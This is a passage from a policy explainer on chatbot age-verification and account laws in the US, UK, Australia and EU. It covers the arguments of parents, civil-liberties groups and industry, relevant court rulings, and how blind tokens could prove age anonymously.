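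Australia similarly requires companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm content to check ages before giving access to it, under industry codes that took effect in March 2026. Its better-known social media ban forbids platforms from letting children under 16 hold accounts, so they can still see whatever a platform shows to logged-out visitors.

The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require accounts or age checks. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, unless parents agree.

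The table shows how each set of rules affects a chatbot without accounts.

| Rules | Account required? | Age check required? | Effect on logged-out use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, committee version | For AI companions | For AI companions | Ends it for companions; requires disclosures elsewhere |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | For known children under 13 | No | Ends it for those children |
| New York | No | Only to offer the restricted features | Allows a restricted version |
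| United Kingdom | No | For pornography | Requires a check before such content |
| Australia, chatbot codes | No | For sexual or self-harm content on some services | Requires a check before such content |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Requires disclosure that it is an AI |

### The argument over compulsory accounts

Parents whose children died have led much of the campaign for these laws. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son Sewell took his own life after talking with an AI chatbot, told the BBC that she could see "this was going to be a disaster for a lot of families" (The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, 2026). Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died in 2025, spoke publicly while New York was considering its bill (Hoodline, 2026). Her family alleges that Adam died by suicide because of his conversations with ChatGPT. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly,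 cited Adam's death as a reason to pass it (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

The sponsors argue that companies won't protect children unless the law requires it. Hawley says chatbots use "fake empathy" to form relationships with children, and Blumenthal told the committee that AI companies can't be trusted to follow their consciences.

Logged-out access weakens any rule that applies only to accounts. A 14-year-old whom OpenAI has moved to the teen version can log out and ask again. Parental controls have the same weakness, since a parent can't read chats that aren't in the child's account.

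The cases behind the GUARD Act mostly involve long relationships with chatbots. Newsmax reported that parents at the committee's session had children who died by suicide or harmed themselves after extended chatbot use. Such a relationship is less likely to form in a logged-out chat that loses its history, although a single conversation can still contain dangerous advice. This supports the committee's decision to require accounts for companions but not for most other chatbots.

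#### What opponents fear

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the original GUARD Act could link every conversation to a verified identity. It argued that activists, undocumented people, transgender people and survivors of abuse often avoid services that make them identify themselves. The tenant could probably produce a driving licence, but she too might decide not to ask if she thought the question would be stored under her name.

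The narrower version answers part of this objection, because she could still ask an ordinary chatbot about eviction without an account. EFF objects that the age checks accepted by the revised bill are still tied to people's real identities. The bill's new options don't help people without documents much, since the bank, device and app-store records must be based on verified ID. The bill also allows "any other commercially reasonable method", which might include estimating age from a face, but a company using that method would risk a penalty if a court disagreed that it qualified.

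NetChoice, an industry group, warned that the bill could lead to the mass collection of highly sensitive personal data, according to IBTimes UK. Senator Alex Padilla, who voted for the bill, also had concerns about the security of that data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked one of its contractors and may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. The GUARD Act would require companies to protect age data and keep it no longer than necessary. That limit would reduce what a thief could find but wouldn't protect a document during the check.

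The CHATBOT Act does not require ID checks, but EFF objects that it imposes the same federal rules on all families (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). EFF expects AI services to collect more information about young users as a result, and it objects to treating a high school senior like a child in elementary school. A parent's access to every conversation could also harm a teenager who wants to ask about abuse at home.

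In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose (2026) considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls usually require an account too, but only for families who choose to use them.

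### What the courts have decided

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that checking adults' ages is an ordinary way to do it. In August, Cruz cited the ruling to support a bill on age checks for pornographic websites, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

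The ruling gives weaker support to age checks on chatbots. Minors have no constitutional right to see the material that Texas restricted, but they do have a right to read about eviction, algebra or depression. A law that made everyone identify themselves before reading about such subjects would affect far more protected speech, and a court might require a stronger justification.

The Supreme Court has also protected anonymous speech, striking down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The case supports the tenant only indirectly because, unlike a leaflet, a question to a chatbot isn't meant for other people to read.

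Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the company behind her son's chatbot declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that they are. If courts eventually decide that they aren't, companies will find it harder to challenge these laws on free-speech grounds, though users might still claim a right to seek information.

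### Proving age without revealing a name

A blind token, which its issuer signs without seeing it, could let someone prove she is an adult without naming herself to the chatbot. For the tenant, this could work as follows:

1. She shows her driving licence to a verification company, which learns her name and date of birth.
2. The verification company confirms to the issuer that she is an adult, without passing on her name. The issuer signs a batch of blinded tokens for her.
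3. She opens a chatbot without an account, and her browser sends one token, which the chatbot checks.

| Company | What it learns during the age check | What it learns when she uses the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Verification company | Her name, date of birth and any photo she provides | Nothing, unless the chatbot contacts it |
| Issuer | That the verification company approved an adult | Nothing |
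| Chatbot company | Nothing | That an adult is asking, plus her question and IP address |

One company could both verify the user and issue the tokens. It would then know her name, but it still couldn't recognise the tokens when she used them, unless it could identify her by her IP address or the timing.

OpenAI's current arrangement doesn't separate what each company knows in this way. The user signs in before Persona checks her age, so the result applies to her account. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells people to open the verification page while logged in.

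In July 2025, the European Commission published a design for an age-verification app with a similar aim. The app is meant to let people prove to a website that they are over 18 without revealing anything else about themselves.

#### Where a blind proof can fail

The token proves only that an adult obtained it. A 17-year-old could get tokens from an older brother or buy them from a stranger. The issuer could limit how many each person receives, but a child needs only one for each visit. Tying tokens to a security chip in the adult's phone would make them harder to pass on, but the user would have to rely on hardware they can't inspect.

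The browser also has to present a new token at every visit, because each one works only once. The chatbot could instead set a cookie containing the word "adult". If everyone's cookie were identical, it wouldn't link the tenant's visits, but anyone could copy it. Giving each cookie a different value would make copying easier to detect, but would also let the company recognise her browser.

Users still have to prove their age to the verification company, so those without documents need another way to do it. A blind token protects users' privacy from the chatbot company, but a breach at the verification company, which opponents fear, could still expose their documents unless that company deletes them as soon as it has checked them.

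New York's law seems to allow age checks by blind token, since it calls for a check that keeps the user anonymous to the company or avoids government ID. The method would also need reasonable protection against circumvention. Under the GUARD Act, a blind token might count as proof of age, but anyone using an AI companion would also need an account. A user could perhaps open one under an invented name, with the token as the only proof. The company could then link that user's conversations to each other without knowing who the user was.

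#### Why proof of age can't identify an offender

Proof that a user is an adult is far too little to single her out, because she shares that trait with a very large group. If 80 percent of a chatbot's users are adults, the proof provides −log₂(0.8), or about 0.3, bits of identifying information.

Because each age-check token looks like anybody else's, the company cannot block one particular adult. If someone asks for help with a crime, the chatbot can refuse and end the session, but they can come back with another token. To recognise them, the company would need a token that carried the same code at every visit, which would also link everything they had asked.

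To trace the man who threatened his former manager, the police would also need a record connecting that code to his name. With an ordinary age check, the verification company might have such a record, and the police could ask for it. Blind tokens leave no such record, so if he had used one, the police could learn from it only that an adult had probably sent the message.
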